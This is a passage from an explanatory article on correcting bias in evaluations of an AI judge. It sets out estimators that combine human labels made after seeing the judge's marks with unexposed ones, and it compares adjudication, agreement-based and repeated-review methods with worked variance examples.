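- An adjudicator gives a final label to a random part of that sample.

The method replaces each item's unknown final label with

$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(\mu_i-g_i) + \frac{R_iV_i}{\pi_i\rho_i}(A_i-\mu_i).$$

As in the original method, $g_i$ is a prediction from the model's score and other known features, $R_i$ indicates whether people label the item, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they do. The new prediction, $\mu_i$, also uses the human labels. $V_i$ is 1 if the adjudicator then reviews the item and 0 otherwise, $\rho_i$ is the probability of that review, and $A_i$ is the adjudicator's label.

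The $g_i$ terms cancel on average as before. Because $V_i/\rho_i$ averages to 1 among the items people have labelled, the $\mu_i$ terms also cancel on average, leaving only the adjudicator's label.

Chew and Williams make four assumptions:

1. The researcher chooses items for human labelling at random, with known probabilities above zero.
2. The researcher chooses which of these items to adjudicate in the same way. The probability may depend on the human labels, so disagreements can have a higher chance of review, but agreements must have some chance too.
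3. The adjudicator's label is the target label.
4. The human labels can contain any kind of error, including shared biases.

The fourth assumption lets the method use exposed labels. If an expert has copied the judge's mark, the method treats the resulting label as one more imperfect clue to the final label.

The third assumption needs particular care because, in many projects, the adjudicator reads the earlier labels before settling a dispute. If those labels came from exposed experts, the adjudicator is exposed too, even if the judge's mark is hidden. Chew and Williams show that their estimate inherits any bias in the adjudicator's labels. To use the method against exposure, the company must fill the top layer with experts who have seen neither the judge's marks nor anyone else's label.

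Chew and Williams tested the method on 50,000 simulated items. Two people labelled a tenth of the items, and in the paper's "realistic" scenario an adjudicator reviewed a quarter of the labelled items. When the analysis treated the two people's majority label as correct, only 57% of the 95% intervals for the share of positive items contained the true share. With the new method, 95% of the intervals did.

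Using the adjudicated labels alone also gave valid intervals, but less precise estimates. For a regression coefficient, adding the other human labels reduced the root-mean-square error by 17% when people made few mistakes and by 10% in the realistic scenario. When the human labels were very unreliable and adjudication was rare, the reduction was only about 1%. In a test on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks, the reduction was about 15%.

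None of these experiments included labels from people who had seen the model's answers. The proof covers such labels, but the precision they add depends on how well they predict the unexposed ones.

### Adding 300 unexposed labels to 2,000 exposed ones

Suppose the company has collected 2,000 exposed labels on randomly chosen answers, with a switch rate of 0.5. Those labels alone give an estimate of 75%, plus or minus 1.3 points, when the true figure is 70%. The company then sends a random 300 of the 2,000 answers to experts who see no earlier verdicts.

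In the simplest version of the method, the judge's mark $J_i$ serves as $g_i$ and the exposed label $Z_i$ serves as $\mu_i$. With $Y_i$ for the unexposed label, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{i\in S_2}(Z_i-J_i) + \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i\in S_3}(Y_i-Z_i),$$

where $S_2$ is the set of 2,000 answers and $S_3$ the set of 300. The judge passes 80%. In a typical sample, exposed experts pass 5 points fewer than the judge, and unexposed experts pass 5 points fewer than exposed ones. The company subtracts both differences and reports 70%.

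The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-J}}{2000} + \left(\frac{1}{300}-\frac{1}{2000}\right)\sigma^2_{Y-Z}.$$

The first part is the variance the company would have if all 2,000 labels were unexposed, and the second is the variance added by having only 300. In the earlier example, $\sigma^2_{Y-J}$ is 0.17. If every expert would give the same unexposed label, $Y$ and $Z$ differ on 9% of answers, with an average difference of 5 points, so $\sigma^2_{Y-Z}$ is 0.0875. The standard error is then 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 if the company uses only the judge and the 300 unexposed labels. The 95% interval shrinks from ±4.7 points to ±3.6.

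But a different person supplies the second label, and experts disagree with one another, so an exposed label predicts the unexposed one less well. The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, at three rates of disagreement between unexposed experts. Each expert still disagrees with the judge on 18% of answers. The last column uses fitted predictions instead of the simple subtractions. For example, if unexposed experts pass 90% of the answers that both the judge and an exposed expert passed, $\mu_i$ is 0.9 for those answers instead of 1.

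| Labels used | Experts disagree on | Simple subtraction | Fitted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unexposed | Any share | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| 300 unexposed and 2,000 exposed | 0% | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| 300 unexposed and 2,000 exposed | 10% | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| 300 unexposed and 2,000 exposed | 20% | 2.48 | 2.17 |

At 20% disagreement, the exposed labels are almost useless. With simple subtraction, they make the estimate less precise than it would be with the 300 unexposed labels alone. Fitted predictions prevent this by giving the exposed labels little weight, but they barely improve on the 2.22 from the unexposed labels alone. The estimate is unbiased in every row, and the company would see how little the exposed labels had helped because it calculates its standard error from the differences it observes.

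The company can't avoid this by asking the same expert to label each of the 300 answers twice, first without seeing the judge's mark and then with it. The correction works only if the exposed labels on the 300 are produced the same way as those on the other 1,700, and an expert who has already chosen a label may respond to the mark differently from one who hasn't.

Even with no disagreement between experts, the 2,000 exposed labels add only as much precision as about 210 more unexposed ones would. A company that already has exposed labels should use them, but buying new ones for this purpose would rarely make sense. If seeing the judge's marks saves experts a third of their time, as it did for Langner and colleagues' annotators, 2,000 exposed labels cost as much as about 1,300 unexposed ones.

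Chew and Williams recommend adjudicating more of the items on which two human labels disagree. The company should not apply this advice to disagreements between its exposed experts and the judge, because copied mistakes are all among the answers on which they agree. Those answers need at least a proportional share of the unexposed labels, which a simple random sample gives them.

### Estimating without any unexposed labels

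Some methods need no trusted labels. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin combine three or more imperfect measurements of each item, such as labels from different models or people. Their method estimates each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between them. If three sources make unrelated mistakes, they will seldom all be wrong together, so frequent agreement suggests they are accurate.

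The method requires the sources' errors to be independent once the true label and the item's observed features are known. Sources may share causes of error as long as the features capture them. For instance, if long texts confuse every source, the researcher can include length as a feature.

Exposure breaks this assumption by directly linking the judge's error to the expert's. At a switch rate of 0.5, among answers that unexposed experts would fail, exposed experts pass half of those that the judge passed and none of those that it failed. No description of the text can account for this link, because the expert's label depends on what was on the screen.

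The error can be large. Suppose the company's three measurements are the judge's mark and labels from two exposed experts, who would have agreed with each other if unexposed and who switch independently half the time. The basic version of the model, without text features, then gives a pass rate of 77%, which is further from the true 70% than the 75% from the exposed labels alone. Because the model treats the copied labels as independent support for the judge, it estimates that the judge passes only 16% of bad answers, when the judge actually passes 47%.

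The company couldn't tell from these figures that anything was wrong, because the model can fit them perfectly. Egami and Shin can test whether the independence assumption is consistent with the data when there are more than three measurements. The company could also treat the judge's mark as a feature and use labels from three or more exposed experts as the measurements. That might work if the experts switched independently, but it would fail if some of the judge's verdicts were more persuasive than others and the features didn't show which.

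Repeated review has a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Each approval then triples the odds that a label is right, so a label that starts at even odds reaches 243 to 1 after five approvals. But if all the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve 90% of wrong labels too, an approval is equally likely whether the label is right or wrong, so the odds stay even however many approvals the label gets.

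Yang and colleagues prove that, in such cases, more inspections of the same label cannot settle whether it is right. They propose asking for a new label instead, which helps if the new label is likely to differ depending on whether the existing one is right. The company should get the new label from an expert who has not seen the judge's mark or the label in dispute. If the bias comes from the answer itself, for example because most people are impressed by its length, a new expert may share it. The company would then need different evidence, such as a check of the answer's citations.

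The JABER system chooses between another inspection, a new label and a final arbiter by jointly tracking whether the label is right and whether reviewers share a bias. In simulations where shared bias made inspections unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and reviews by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately. The proof that JABER makes the best choices assumes that the strength of the shared bias is known. When the bias comes from seeing the judge's marks, the company needs some unexposed labels to measure its strength.
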